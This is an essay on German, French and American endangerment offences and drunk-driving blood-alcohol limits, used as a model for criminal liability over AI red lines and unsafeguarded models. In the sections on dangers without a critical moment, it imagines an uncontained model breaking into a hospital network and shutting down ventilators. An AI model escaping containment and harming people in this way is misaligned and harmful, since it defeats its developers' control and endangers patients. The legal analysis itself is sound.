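# Abstract and concrete endangerment offences as a model for AI red lines

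## What is an endangerment offence, and how does it differ from banning possession or harm?

An endangerment offence is the crime of creating a danger to something the law protects, and it is complete even if no harm follows. A drunk driver who gets home without incident, for example, has still committed a crime. Lawyers use the term "protected interest" (*Rechtsgut* in German) for what an offence exists to protect, such as life, bodily integrity or public safety. Criminal lawyers in continental Europe, especially Germany, divide endangerment offences into two main types. Concrete endangerment offences require proof that a particular person or thing was in danger. Abstract endangerment offences prohibit a type of conduct because it is generally dangerous, and the prosecution need not show any danger in the case at hand.

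Most of these offences concern old hazards such as fire, traffic, explosives and pollution. Their use for AI is new. Italy's offence of omitting AI safety measures took effect on 30 September 2026.

### Five points of intervention

A legislature that wants to reduce drunk-driving deaths can act at five points, from having a car to hitting someone with it.

| Point of intervention | The driver | Type of offence | What the prosecution must prove |
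|---|---|---|---|
| Having the means | Keeps a car and a bottle of whisky | Possession offence | Control of the forbidden thing |
| Preparing | Takes the car to a party, planning to drink and drive home | Preparation offence | A preparatory step and, usually, the plan behind it |
| Acting dangerously in general | Drives home drunk on an empty road | Abstract endangerment | The forbidden conduct |
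| Putting someone in actual danger | Drives drunk, and a cyclist has to dive for the verge | Concrete endangerment | The conduct, and a particular person or thing in danger because of it |
| Causing injury | Hits the cyclist | Result offence | The injury, and conduct that caused it |

In the case of cars, German law does not intervene at the first two points. Owning a car and a bottle of whisky is no crime, and neither is setting off for the party with a bad plan. A legislature could go further and ban people with several drunk-driving convictions from keeping a car. That would be a possession offence, which punishes having control of a forbidden thing, whatever the holder does with it. Such offences exist for worse hazards. For example, under section 327 of the German *Criminal Code* (1998), anyone who possesses a nuclear facility without the required permit faces up to five years in prison.

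Preparation offences require a planned offence as well as control of an item. Section 310 of the Code applies to a person who produces, procures or stores explosives only if they do so in preparation for an explosion that would endanger others. The penalty is six months to five years.

The third point is section 316, the ordinary offence of drunk driving. It applies to anyone who drives in traffic while unfit to do so safely because of alcohol or drugs. Courts tie this unfitness to blood-alcohol limits. The offence does not require any actual danger, so it covers someone who drives at walking pace on an empty road. The maximum sentence is one year in prison, even for a driver who was merely negligent, for instance in not realising they were still drunk the next morning.

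Section 315c covers the same drunk driver but also requires that the driver "thereby" endanger another person's life or limb, or someone else's property of significant value. Courts look for something close to a near miss. This extra element raises the maximum sentence to five years. Section 316 then no longer applies, so the driver is not punished twice for a single drive.

A result offence requires a specified outcome. However badly someone drove, for example, they can be convicted of negligent killing only if the prosecution proves that their driving caused a death.

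Section 315d, on illegal motor racing, covers the last three points in a single provision. Taking part in a race as a driver carries up to two years in prison. If the driver endangers someone, the maximum rises to five years. If the driver causes a death or serious damage to someone's health, the range is normally one to ten years. The earlier the law intervenes, the less the prosecution has to prove and the lighter the penalty tends to be. The standard objection to early intervention is that it also punishes more people whose conduct would have caused no harm.

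### Endangering without meaning to harm

Attempt has no row in the table because a person always attempts some other offence. Under section 22 of the German Code, a person attempts an offence by taking "a direct and immediate step" towards committing it as they imagine it. Attempting a serious crime, meaning one with a minimum sentence of one year, is always punishable. Attempting a lesser crime is punishable only if the statute expressly says so, and section 316 does not. If a friend stops a drunk person at the car door, that person has therefore committed no offence under section 316.

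Attempt differs from endangerment in the aim of the person acting. Suppose two drivers narrowly miss the same cyclist. The first was aiming at the cyclist, and the second was drunk and noticed the cyclist too late. The first driver has attempted to kill or injure the cyclist, while the second has only endangered them.

The legal philosopher Duff (2005), in *Criminalizing Endangerment*, distinguishes endangering people from attacking them. Duff defines an attack as an act or omission intended to harm some interest, and an attempt as an attack that fails. To endanger someone is to create a significant risk that they will suffer harm, and a risk is significant if it gives a reason to refrain from the conduct or to take precautions. If no harm results, an attacker has failed, whereas a person who merely endangered others may well be relieved. Duff also thinks the wrongs differ, because an attacker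 shows hostility towards the victim's interests, while a person who culpably endangers others shows indifference by failing to care about those interests as they should.

Section 15 of the German Criminal Code limits criminal liability to intentional conduct unless a provision expressly extends it to negligence, as the traffic offences do. A drunk driver who negligently causes the danger still faces up to two years in prison under section 315c. Even the intentional version requires intention only as to the driving and the danger, not as to any injury.

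Conversely, in German law a person can be guilty of an attempt that endangered nobody. Section 23 allows a court to waive or reduce the penalty where the offender, through gross ignorance, did not realise that the attempt could never have succeeded. The court would not need this discretion if such attempts were lawful. Duff's account is narrower, since it requires an attack to involve conduct that threatens harm as well as the intention to cause it. Endangerment does not require any wish to harm. *Crimes of Endangerment* (2022), a chapter comparing German and English law, accordingly counts attempts as endangerment only in a wide sense and sets them aside.

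Endangerment law therefore tends to be piecemeal. A general rule on attempts can apply to many crimes, but as Duff points out, English and American law have no equally general offence of endangerment. The closest is "reckless endangerment" in the Model Penal Code, an American template for state criminal codes, which covers only risks of serious physical injury. Under English law, endangering others is a crime only in the specific ways that a statute or precedent names. The German Code also has separate provisions for fire, explosions, radiation, floods, poisoned water, traffic and dangerous building work.

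### Being dangerous and endangering

Possession offences and abstract endangerment offences are easy to confuse because both allow a conviction when nobody was ever at risk. A possession offence requires only that the accused controlled the thing, whereas an endangerment offence requires conduct, meaning an act or a failure to do something the person ought to have done.

Duff illustrates the point with a patient who has an infectious disease. There is a danger that visitors will catch it, but the patient endangers them only by failing to do something that would protect them, such as keeping apart. Likewise, people with a violent disposition may be dangerous, but they endanger others only when they begin to act on it. The same reasoning applies to objects. A crate of dynamite in a locked and guarded store is dangerous, but its owner starts to endanger people by carrying it through a crowd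 or leaving the store open.

A teaching chart from the Universität Heidelberg distinguishes endangerment offences from preparation offences by how the danger arises. It describes drunk driving as creating a situation that the offender can no longer control and that can easily lead to danger or injury. A preparation offence, such as preparing to counterfeit, creates a potential that the offender or someone else may later use to do harm. Printing plates do no harm until someone decides to use them, whereas drunk driving can cause injury without any further decision. This difference affects how much blame can attach to the early act, and possession is like preparation in this respect.

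Statutes sometimes mix the categories. Section 327 lists operating a nuclear facility and possessing one in the same sentence and sets the same penalty for both.

### The aptitude offence

The aptitude offence (*Eignungsdelikt*) is an intermediate type between abstract and concrete endangerment. It requires conduct capable of causing harm, but not proof that anyone was exposed. The standard example is section 325 of the German Criminal Code, on air pollution. Its first subsection applies to a person who, while operating a facility and in breach of duties under administrative law, alters the air in a way "capable of causing damage to the health of another" outside the site. It also covers changes capable of damaging animals, plants or valuable property. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or three if the operator was negligent.

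Suppose the manager of a smelter switches off its filters, in breach of the plant's permit, and the wind carries the fumes over a deserted industrial estate. A charge of concrete endangerment would fail because nobody was there. An abstract offence of running a smelter without filters would be complete as soon as the manager switched them off, whatever the plant emitted. Section 325 falls between the two. The prosecution does not have to show that anyone breathed the fumes, but it does have to show that the plant's emissions made the air capable of damaging someone's health. That will usually require measurements and an expert.

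Terminology for these offences varies. Universität Tübingen (2024), in a worksheet for law students, classes section 325(1) as a "potential" endangerment offence. Austria's Supreme Court, the OGH (1991), used both that name and "abstract-concrete" for an Austrian provision of the same type. The court held that in such offences a judge must find that the conduct was typically apt to cause a concrete danger, but need not find that it did. The Heidelberg chart classes the whole group of environmental offences as accumulation offences, on the reasoning that one discharge may do no relevant damage but many similar ones together will. The same emissions can fit both descriptions.

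In the neighbouring section 325a, a small change of wording separates the two types of offence. The first subsection covers noise from a facility if the noise is capable of damaging health, which makes it an aptitude offence. The second covers noise, vibrations and radiation that actually endanger someone's health, animals or property, which makes it a concrete endangerment offence. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Strafrechts* (2026), a bill to carry out an EU directive on environmental crime, would turn the second subsection into an aptitude offence too. It would also rewrite section 325, keeping the capability test but removing the requirement that a facility be in operation. The rewritten offence would cover only changes to the air of a significant extent, which would exclude smoke from a barbecue. Parliament was still considering the bill in July 2026.

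Section 325 requires a breach of a duty under administrative law as well as a capability to cause harm, and the breach matters just as much in practice. Petzsche and Bohn (2026) observe in *Das Reformgesetz zum Umweltstrafrecht* that German environmental criminal law primarily punishes disobedience to the authorities, and pollution only secondarily. An operator who keeps to the terms of a permit is generally safe from prosecution, even if the permit is out of date and the damage is severe. Critics call this the "permit shield". An offence that depends on breaching an administrative duty can be no better than the permits and safety rules that define the duty.

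### Where AI red lines fit

An AI red line is a limit on AI that nobody is ever supposed to cross, set by law, by agreement or by a developer's own policy. Some red lines are capability thresholds, which impose a restriction or require a safeguard once a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. They resemble possession rules because they depend on what the model can do, regardless of how anyone uses it. Behavioural red lines forbid an AI system from doing certain things, such as breaking into other computers. They resemble harm rules because nobody has crossed the line until the forbidden event occurs. Neither resemblance is exact, because a threshold that triggers a duty to add safeguards already governs conduct, and a system can cross a behavioural line before anyone is hurt.

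Safeguards are technical and organisational measures that make harm from a capable model less likely. They include filters, limits on access, containment, monitoring, training the model to refuse dangerous requests, and security for the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work). A developer can run a model without safeguards in deployment (making it available to outsiders) or in internal use (running it only inside the organisation). Deployment includes open-weight release, in which the developer publishes the weights and anyone can download, run and alter the model.

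Running a highly capable model without safeguards fits neither a red line on capability nor one on behaviour. A limit on capability alone treats models with and without safeguards the same, and a limit on behaviour doesn't apply until the system has misbehaved. The law could instead forbid, as endangerment, what a person or company does or fails to do before any harm occurs. The question is whether this would work better than relying on bans on possession and harmful conduct, and what form the offence should take.

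## How do courts decide that someone was actually in danger?

In a concrete endangerment case, the prosecution must prove the danger as a fact, just as it must prove the death in a homicide case. Much of the German case law on this point concerns section 315c of the *Criminal Code*, on endangering road traffic, and section 315b, which covers interference with traffic, such as damaging vehicles. Both sections describe the required danger in the same words.

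For a conviction under section 315c, the prosecution must prove four things:

- The accused drove while unfit to do so safely, because of alcohol, drugs, or a mental or physical deficiency. Alternatively, the accused carelessly and in gross breach of the traffic rules committed one of seven listed faults, such as ignoring a right of way or reversing on a motorway.
- Another person's life or limb, or someone else's property of significant value, was in danger.
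- The bad driving caused that danger.
- The accused acted intentionally or negligently, both in the driving and in causing the danger.

### The near-miss test

The Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, or BGH), Germany's highest criminal court, has a settled test for this danger, which it sets out in full in *4 StR 42/25* (2025), a ruling on a drunk car thief. All drunk driving carries some latent danger, but section 315c requires that the drive led to a critical situation, in which a particular person or thing was so unsafe that whether harm followed depended only on chance. Judges assess this in hindsight and from general experience. They look for a near miss, after which an uninvolved observer would think that everyone had been lucky to escape harm.

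Suppose a very drunk driver goes home along an empty country road with only grass beside it. On a bend the car crosses the centre line, stays on the wrong side for a hundred metres and drifts back. Anyone coming the other way would probably have died, but there was no particular person or thing whose safety the court could assess. The driver is therefore guilty of ordinary drunk driving under section 316, but not of the offence under section 315c.

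This time, a cyclist is on the bend. The car crosses the line at the same point and speed as on the empty road, and misses the cyclist's handlebars by a few centimetres because the cyclist has just steered towards the verge to avoid a pothole. The driver has now committed concrete endangerment, because only the pothole prevented a collision. If the driver had instead seen the cyclist from far off, slowed down and steered back in good time, section 315c would again not apply, however frightened the cyclist was.

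A near miss can be hard to tell from a merely alarming event. In the BGH's *4 StR 492/25* (2025), a man threw a broken-down bicycle off a bridge onto a motorway, where it landed a few seconds' drive ahead of a car. The shocked driver swerved into the left lane, hooting and braking hard to warn the traffic behind, and the next driver jerked the wheel and got past too. The trial court treated this as completed endangerment, but the BGH disagreed. It looks for signs such as full emergency braking, swerving that the driver can no longer control, or a massive loss of control. Braking "hard" suggested that the first driver still had braking power in reserve, and a person who can hoot and think of the cars behind is still in control of the vehicle. The man remained guilty of attempted murder because he had accepted that someone might die, and his sentence of six years and nine months stood.

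The BGH added that an escape does not rule out danger. If the cyclist on the bend survives only thanks to unusually quick reactions, that is still a near miss. A trial court does not always have to establish exact speeds and distances, but it does have to describe what happened, and convictions fail when it does not. The car thief had left the road at excessive speed and wrecked the car against a wall. The BGH overturned the endangerment conviction because the stolen car itself does not count as endangered property and the trial court had not established what the wall was worth or how much damage it had faced. In *4 StR 391/24* (2025), the BGH found it insufficient that the lower court had described a driver's passenger as "strongly endangered" without explaining why. The lower court had also not shown danger to any property worth more than 750 euros, the BGH's threshold for significant value.

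### Why a high risk is not enough

A faulty machine can make an accident much more likely without putting anyone in concrete danger. In the BGH's *4 StR 340/11* (2011), a woman had someone cut into a brake hose on her father's car, hoping that he would crash and injure himself. The cut reduced the braking effect by up to half in an emergency stop. The next day the father drove into a street with a 30 km/h limit, tried to stop for oncoming traffic and at first felt no response. He pressed harder, pulled the handbrake and stopped without hitting anything. The court held that driving with damaged brakes only increases the general risk of an accident, perhaps considerably. Since no near miss had followed, the woman was guilty only of instigating an attempt.

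The BGH had taken the opposite view in 1984. *Der Anwendungsbereich konkreter Gefährdungsdelikte mit vorsätzlicher Leibes- oder Lebensgefährdungskomponente de lege ferenda* (Steins, 2023) describes the case, in which a man tore off the front brake line of his wife's car. She reversed slowly into the entrance of a car park, noticed the defect and parked again. The court found a concrete danger because driving without a brake line carries a high risk that the driver cannot control, whether or not anyone else is near. Steins objects that this reasoning turns an offence that requires an outcome into one that requires only conduct, and so blurs the line between concrete and abstract endangerment. The later ruling on the brake hose avoids this problem, but it treats a seriously sabotaged car as no more than a general hazard.

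The test also doesn't set a minimum probability. In the 1950s the BGH asked whether harm had been more likely than not. As Steins recounts, a Bavarian court objected in 1962 that there can be danger even when harm is the less likely outcome. The following year the BGH dropped percentages because there was no binding scale, and asked instead whether harm had been a remote possibility or a close one. In the 1970s and 1980s chance became part of the definition, meaning that the offender had lost control of events. An expert's estimate that an activity has a one in twenty chance of causing a disaster would therefore not establish a concrete danger, and the court would still ask who nearly came to harm and when.

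### Cause and state of mind

The danger must come from the fault that the statute describes. The car thief was speeding, but his blood-alcohol level was 0.36 per mille, far below the level at which courts treat every driver as unfit. The BGH therefore told the retrial court to examine more carefully whether he was unfit to drive and, if so, whether this had caused the crash.

However, a contributing cause is enough. The BGH's *4 StR 236/25* (2025) concerned a man who had raced his car along country roads, reaching about 231 km/h. He took a blind bend at about twice the speed that would have let him stop within the distance he could see. An oncoming car was slightly over the middle of the road. His car scraped it, then hit another car head-on, killing both people inside. In guidance for the retrial, the court explained that the danger must be of the kind that the ban on racing is meant to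 prevent. The racing may still be sufficiently linked to the danger even if a near miss would also have occurred at a lawful speed, for instance because the racing threatened to make the damage worse. Another driver's share of the blame does not rule out this link.

To endanger someone intentionally, the driver must know the circumstances that make a near miss an obvious possibility and at least be resigned to one happening. Knowing that drunk driving is dangerous is not enough. The driver in the BGH's *4 StR 43/26* (2026) knew he was unfit to drive, but did not notice that he was going the wrong way along a motorway. Travelling at about 130 km/h, he hit a car head-on, killing its driver and seriously injuring two passengers. The trial court inferred that he had accepted the danger to others. The BGH rejected this inference because he believed he was on the correct carriageway, and so knew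 only of the abstract danger of driving drunk. His conviction stood because section 315c also covers a driver who intentionally drives while unfit and negligently causes the danger. Under section 11 of the Code, that combination still counts as an intentional offence.

How much a driver must foresee depends on the case. The BGH overturned the racing driver's conviction because the trial court had not established whether he foresaw that an oncoming car might be on his side of the road. He did not have to picture every detail, but he did have to foresee this essential point.

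Under these rules, a similar offence for AI would probably catch very few managers if it were limited to intention. A manager who knows that the company is running a powerful model without containment knows of a general danger, but intention to endanger also requires foreseeing, at least in outline, how particular people might come close to harm. A charge of attempt would not fill the gap, since it worked against the woman with the brake hose and the man with the bicycle only because they had the necessary intention.

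### France: breach of a specific safety duty

French law relies more on the breach of a rule than on the critical moment. Raschel's university course *Les risques d'atteintes à la vie ou à l'intégrité physique* explains article 223-1 of the French Criminal Code, which dates from 1994. Before then, carelessness towards other people was punishable only if it injured or killed someone. The article applies to anyone who directly exposes others to an immediate risk of death, mutilation or permanent disability through the "manifestly deliberate" breach of a specific duty of care or safety. The maximum penalty is one year in prison and a fine of 15,000 euros. The offender must mean to break the rule but need not want anyone to be harmed.

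The duty must come from a statute or a general regulation, and it must prescribe precise conduct that leaves no room for personal judgement. A landlord's duty to remove lead paint qualifies, but a doctor's professional duty to provide conscientious care does not. The provisions setting out the French health minister's responsibilities did not qualify either, so they could not support a prosecution over the handling of Covid-19. A company's internal rules do not count, so an AI developer that deliberately ignored its own published safety policy would fall outside article 223-1 unless a law or regulation imposed the same precise duty.

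In 2015 France's highest court, the Cour de cassation, held that breaking the rule by driving far above the limit on a motorway was not enough without some further behaviour that directly exposed others to immediate risk. "Immediate" describes the causal chain, not the timing, and the court has defined it as a high probability of harm. A captain who knowingly overloaded a passenger ship committed the offence even in fine weather on a calm sea, where a German court would have struggled to find a near miss. In 2025 the court applied the offence to a doctor who had falsely certified that a child was vaccinated against tetanus. Raschel doubts that the risk of infection was immediate, and finds the case law on this requirement far from consistent. French courts seem able to punish conduct whose danger is delayed, provided the legislature has already written a precise rule against it.

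### The American model: recklessness and catastrophe

Under section 211.2 of the Model Penal Code, it is a misdemeanour to recklessly engage in conduct that "places or may place another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury", whether or not the conduct happens in traffic or breaches a specific rule. Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, so a person who never thought of the risk is not guilty. If someone knowingly points a gun at another person, the section presumes both recklessness and danger, even if the person holding the gun believed it was empty.

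States differ on whether their reckless endangerment laws include the words "may place", which seem to cover more than actual danger. Pennsylvania's law includes them (WomensLaw, *Recklessly endangering another person*). New York's basic offence requires conduct that "creates a substantial risk" of serious physical injury (New York State Senate, *Reckless endangerment in the second degree*, 2014). The more serious New York offence, a felony, requires a grave risk of death and "depraved indifference to human life" (New York State Senate, *Reckless endangerment in the first degree*).

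Under section 220.2 of the Model Penal Code, it is a felony to purposely, knowingly or recklessly cause a catastrophe by fire, flood, poison gas, radioactive material or "any other means of causing potentially widespread injury or damage". Recklessly creating a risk of catastrophe by such means is a misdemeanour. So is knowingly or recklessly failing to take reasonable measures to prevent a catastrophe, if the person had a legal duty to act or had caused or agreed to the threatening act. New Jersey has a similar offence, and the New Jersey Courts' *Recklessly Risking Widespread Injury or Damage* (2005), a model jury instruction, requires proof only that the defendant recklessly created such a risk.

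This offence fits the dangers people fear from advanced AI better than section 315c does, because the prosecution need not identify a potential victim. It is unclear whether it covers software. The phrase "any other means" is broad enough, but a court might limit it to physical forces like those in the list. The penalties are also modest for conduct that could kill thousands, since risking a catastrophe without causing one is a misdemeanour.

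### Could reckless endangerment reach AI developers?

In an online forum post, a writer who is not a lawyer asks whether it is already illegal to build a technology that could kill many people if it malfunctioned, and answers "yes and no". The writer suggests that existing reckless endangerment laws might apply because they plausibly cover shoddy work on a safety-critical system, such as a bridge built with substandard materials, and AI companies' development practices fit that description. The writer also compares an uncontrolled AI system to a dangerous pet whose owner fails to restrain it.

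The main objection, according to the same post, is that American courts dislike speculating about what might kill people. They are more comfortable punishing conduct that resembles something that has killed before. Driving passengers through a police chase is a clear case of endangerment, and a court would presumably treat a van or a boat like a car. It is much less clear what an AI system going out of control resembles. The post proposes starting from deaths in which chatbots have already played a part, and notes that Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI because someone used ChatGPT to help plan a university shooting that killed two people.

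That investigation follows actual deaths, so it is a poor test of whether endangerment alone would be enough. A chatbot's role in a shooting is also little evidence of the chance that a model will escape its developer's control. Still, the objection is more about the difficulty of proof than about what the law requires. Section 211.2 does not require an earlier death of the same kind, but the prosecution would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the risk was substantial and that the developer consciously disregarded it. Internal warnings might establish the developer's awareness, but expert disagreement about the size of the risk would help the defence.

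### Dangers without a critical moment

Some AI incidents would fit the German test. Suppose a model running without containment gets into a hospital's network and starts shutting down ventilators, and a technician who happens to be in the building shuts the model down just in time. This case has the identifiable patients and the critical moment that the test looks for, and the patients escape harm only by luck.

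Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. Thousands of people download it, and for two years nothing happens. On the day of release no particular person is close to harm, and each download only raises the general risk, like driving with the damaged brake hose. The critical moment, if there is one, may come in a private laboratory in another country, after a stranger has decided to misuse the model. The authorities might learn of it only once people had fallen ill. The danger element in Italy's new article 437-bis raises the same difficulty.

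Internal use also makes it harder to prove that anyone was in danger. A company that runs a capable model for six months without monitoring may have had several near misses or none. The company is at fault for not monitoring the model, but without that monitoring nobody can prove what happened.

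## How does the law fix a general danger line, as in drunk driving?

Under an abstract endangerment offence, the prosecution does not have to prove a near miss, but someone still has to decide which conduct is dangerous in general. The danger from alcohol rises gradually with each drink, and there is no clear point at which a safe driver becomes unsafe, but a criminal court still has to find the driver guilty or not guilty.

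### Two routes to a conviction

Section 316 of the German *Criminal Code* makes it an offence to drive while unfit to do so, but it sets no blood-alcohol limit. The courts have set one, and there are now two ways to prove the offence.

Proving that a driver was unfit takes little more than a blood test if the result is 1.1 per mille (1.1 grams of alcohol per kilogram of blood) or above, because the law conclusively treats every driver of a motor vehicle at that level as unfit. The accused can dispute the test or deny having driven, but tolerating alcohol well or having driven faultlessly is no defence.

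The second route applies from about 0.3 per mille, but the prosecution must prove unfitness with additional evidence. This is typically a driving error that a sober person would probably not have made, or slurred speech and an unsteady walk when the police stop the car. The lower the reading, the stronger this evidence has to be. For example, speeding was weak evidence against the car thief with 0.36 per mille, because thieves also speed when they are sober.

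German lawyers distinguish "absolute" from "relative" unfitness to drive. The terms refer to how the unfitness is proved, not to degrees of drunkenness. A driver with 0.7 per mille who drifts across the centre line of a straight road may be just as unfit in law as one with 1.5 per mille who has made no mistake.

The law also sets an administrative limit below the criminal one. Under section 24a of the Road Traffic Act, driving with 0.5 per mille or more is a regulatory offence even if the driver shows no sign of impairment. A first offender normally pays a fine of 500 euros and loses the right to drive for a month, but does not get a criminal conviction. Someone who drives home without error at 0.7 per mille therefore commits the regulatory offence but not the crime.

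### How the court arrived at 1.1

The BGH set the present line in a decision of 28 June 1990, reprinted in the law journal Neue Justiz (1990). The line is the sum of a base value, at which the court is satisfied that nobody can drive safely, and a safety margin that protects the accused against errors in measuring blood alcohol.

The previous line, from 1966, was 1.3 per mille. Experts at the federal health office had advised that every driver was unfit to drive at a level somewhere between 1.0 and 1.1, and had proposed a limit of 1.2, including a margin of 0.15. The court gave drivers the benefit of the doubt on both figures, taking 1.1 as its base value and rounding the margin up to 0.2 because some laboratories were still unreliable.

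In 1990 the court lowered the base value to 1.0. It relied mainly on driving trials, in which people drove after drinking, because such trials test the whole task rather than a single ability such as eyesight or reaction time. It also pointed out that traffic had become denser and faster since 1966, so the same loss of ability now put others at greater risk. The 1966 experts had gone above 1.0 only because of one set of accident statistics. The court replied that their conclusion was an evaluation of the figures, not a provable fact, and that only judges could evaluate scientific findings for legal purposes.

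Some researchers wanted a lower limit. Krüger, in *Absolute Fahruntüchtigkeit bei 1,0 Promille*, called 1.0 the wrongly set limit, and the court cited him for the view that drivers are already unfit at 0.7 or 0.8. The court stayed at 1.0 because it wanted near certainty that no driver above the line was fit, however skilled or used to alcohol. Many people are dangerous drivers well below that line, so it does not mark the point at which drunk driving becomes dangerous.

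The new margin came from a 1988 trial in which laboratories analysed the same samples. According to the rest of the decision in Neue Justiz, the largest deviation for any combination of methods was just under 0.05 per mille. The court doubled this to 0.1, partly because not every laboratory had taken part and partly because the samples were serum, not whole blood. It also required each laboratory to confirm that it had passed such a trial, and a line of 1.15 applied to a laboratory's results until it had done so. Better measurement, rather than a new view of the danger, thus accounts for half of the drop from 1.3 to 1.1.

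The BGH (1999) later decided how much precision an individual case requires. Police had stopped a man at a routine check, and the trial judgment contained no mention of any fault in his driving. Four analyses of his blood gave 1.03, 1.11, 1.13 and 1.13 per mille, an average of exactly 1.10. He argued that the results were too scattered and that a line of 1.15 should therefore apply. The BGH held that the average counts if the gap between the highest and lowest results is no more than a tenth of the average. Here the gap was 0.10 and the permitted maximum 0.11. A further statistical check would usually need an expert witness, which the court thought disproportionate given the number of drunk-driving cases.

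### Who should set the number?

Judges could move the line in 1990 because parliament had not written it into the statute. Five days before the BGH's decision, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on the complaint of a driver who had provisionally lost his licence because a lower court was already applying the 1.1 limit. According to HVBG's *Promille-Grenze für absolute Fahruntüchtigkeit* (1991), a circular from the federation of German accident insurers, the court held that because section 316 names no limit, judges may take account of new science and better measurement without breaching the constitutional rules against vague and retroactive criminal laws. In the court's view, only the state of knowledge had changed, not the judgement that driving while unfit is wrong.

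This is convenient for the courts but hard on some drivers. Someone who drove with 1.2 per mille in the spring of 1990 was below the published line at the time, but could be above a new, lower line by the time of the trial.

American states write the blood alcohol limit into the statute. Under a "per se" law, as *Preventing Impaired Driving* explains, the prosecution needs no evidence of impairment beyond the reading itself. Drivers can look up the limit in advance, but changing it takes legislation in every state. According to *CDC Grand Rounds*, a publication of the US public health agency, Indiana adopted the first limit, 0.15 per cent, in 1939, and states began moving to 0.10 in the 1960s. A limit of 0.08 became the near-uniform standard only in the early 2000s. American figures are in grams per 100 millilitres, so multiplying them by ten gives a rough German equivalent.

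### What the crash studies measured

Driving trials show that alcohol makes people drive worse, but not how many more crashes result. Researchers estimate the increase in crashes with case-control studies, which compare drivers who have crashed with drivers who have not.

The classic example is the Grand Rapids study, which Borkenstein and colleagues published in 1964. They compared the breath-alcohol levels of about 6,000 drivers involved in crashes in Grand Rapids, Michigan, with those of about 7,600 drivers passing places where crashes had happened. Compton and Berning (2015), in *Drug and Alcohol Crash Risk*, credit it as the first study to firmly establish the link between alcohol level and crash risk. The risk was higher even at moderate alcohol levels and grew rapidly from 0.10.

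Compton and Berning, of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reported on a newer study with closer matching. For 20 months, research teams in Virginia Beach, Virginia, went to crashes at all hours and asked the drivers for breath samples. One week later they returned to the same spot, on the same weekday and at the same time, and picked two drivers at random who were travelling in the same direction. People drink more at night and at weekends, so without this matching the estimated effect of alcohol would also include the effects of darkness and fatigue.

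The teams collected breath samples from 3,353 drivers who had crashed and 6,868 who had not. Alcohol levels were 0.08 or more in 2.83 per cent of the drivers who had crashed and 0.38 per cent of those who had not. The table lists the estimated risks, adjusted for age and sex, next to the legal limits.

| Alcohol level, US (German equivalent) | Crash risk compared with a sober driver | Legal significance |
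|---|---|---|
| 0.03 (about 0.3) | 1.2 times | Lowest level for a German conviction, with further evidence of unfitness |
| 0.05 (about 0.5) | 2.1 times | German regulatory offence; criminal limit in Utah |
| 0.08 (about 0.8) | 3.9 times | Criminal limit in other US states |
| 0.11 (about 1.1) | 6.7 times | Conclusive unfitness in Germany |
| 0.15 (about 1.5) | 12.2 times | Higher penalties in Washington State |

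The risk rises more and more steeply with blood alcohol, but it never jumps at a point that would be an obvious place for the limit. A legislature that chooses 0.05 treats a doubled risk as too much, while the BGH chose a level at which it could rule out that any driver was still fit to drive.

The estimates are least reliable at the lower alcohol levels, which are the ones in political dispute. Only 41 of the 10,221 drivers were between 0.05 and 0.08, and the difference between the two groups in that range was not statistically significant. The doubled risk at 0.05 comes from a smooth curve fitted to all the data. The same curve gives drivers at 0.01 about half the risk of sober drivers. That is more likely due to the kind of people who stop after one drink, or to the small amount of data, than to any benefit from alcohol.

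The estimated risk also depends on the model used. At a blood alcohol level of 0.10, a model from an earlier American study gives 2.7 times the sober risk, while Compton and Berning's gives 5.6 times. However, when they used the same model for both studies, they found no significant difference between the risk curves. Two-thirds of the crashes in Virginia Beach damaged only property, and just 15 were fatal. The researchers also had to leave out anyone too impaired to give informed consent, which may have made the highest alcohol levels look less dangerous than they are.

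### Do drivers respond to the line?

A well-placed line can still fail to change how people behave. Hansen (2015), in *Punishment and Deterrence*, tested the effect of the penalties using a regression-discontinuity design, which compares people just below a cutoff with people just above it. In Washington State, a driver whose breath test reads 0.079 is below the criminal limit, and one whose test reads 0.081 is over it. The two are equally dangerous, and nobody can control their drinking precisely enough to choose which side of the limit they land on. If drivers just over the limit reoffend less, the likeliest reason is what happened to them after the test.

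Hansen used police breath tests from 1999 to 2007 and followed each driver for four years. About 10.3 per cent of drivers just below 0.08 were stopped again and either took or refused another test. The figure was about 2 percentage points, or 17 per cent, lower for drivers just above 0.08. At 0.15, the minimum jail term for a first offence doubles from 24 to 48 hours, and drivers lose their licence for a year instead of 90 days. Reoffending fell by about another percentage point, or 9 per cent, at that line. Drivers just above and just below the lines were similar in age, sex, race and record, and there was no sign that the police had raised readings to put drivers over the limit.

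These results cover only people the police had already caught, so they do not measure how many others decide not to drive after drinking because a limit exists. The data also omit drunk drives that the police never noticed. Hansen attributes most of the effect to fear of further punishment, but could not rule out some contribution from treatment programmes or from licence suspensions that kept people from driving. In the working-paper version, Hansen also concluded that cutting the limit to 0.05 would save relatively few lives, and that penalties rising steadily with the alcohol level would do more to deter the drivers most likely to kill someone.

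Utah's lower limit took effect at the end of 2018, and by June 2026 no other state had followed, according to FOX 13 News' *New study says Utah's .05 DUI level led to fewer alcohol-related crash*. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Alcohol Out of the Driver's Seat* reports that opponents had predicted more arrests and no gain in safety. By NHTSA's count, arrests instead fell from 8,828 in 2016, the last full year before the vote, to 8,512 in 2019. More than a fifth of drinkers told NHTSA's researchers that they had changed their habits, most often by arranging a sober ride home.

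Early safety figures also looked good. WEIS Radio reported that NHTSA found Utah's fatal crash rate fell by 19.8 per cent between 2016 and 2019, compared with 5.6 per cent in the rest of the country. The number of fatal crashes fell from 259 to 225, and a small state's figures can change that much for other reasons.

Deaths in later years make it harder to call the law a lasting success. The *Report on Utah's 0.05 BAC Law* (2024) lists 27 alcohol-related deaths in 2019, then 48, 61 and 67 in the following three years, and 47 in 2023. Total road deaths rose too, but the alcohol-related share went from about 11 per cent in 2019 to 21 per cent in 2022. The rise does not prove that the law failed, because dangerous driving increased across the United States during the pandemic, but the 2019 figures alone make the law look more effective than the later ones do.

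Two teams have compared Utah with its neighbours and reached different conclusions. Portillo, Sugiarto and Willardsen (2024), in *Drink…Then Drive Away*, found only a temporary fall in accidents, mostly those that damaged only property, and no matching fall in insurance claims. They suspect that some drivers who had been drinking stopped reporting minor collisions, which would mean that the stricter law changed reporting more than it changed driving.

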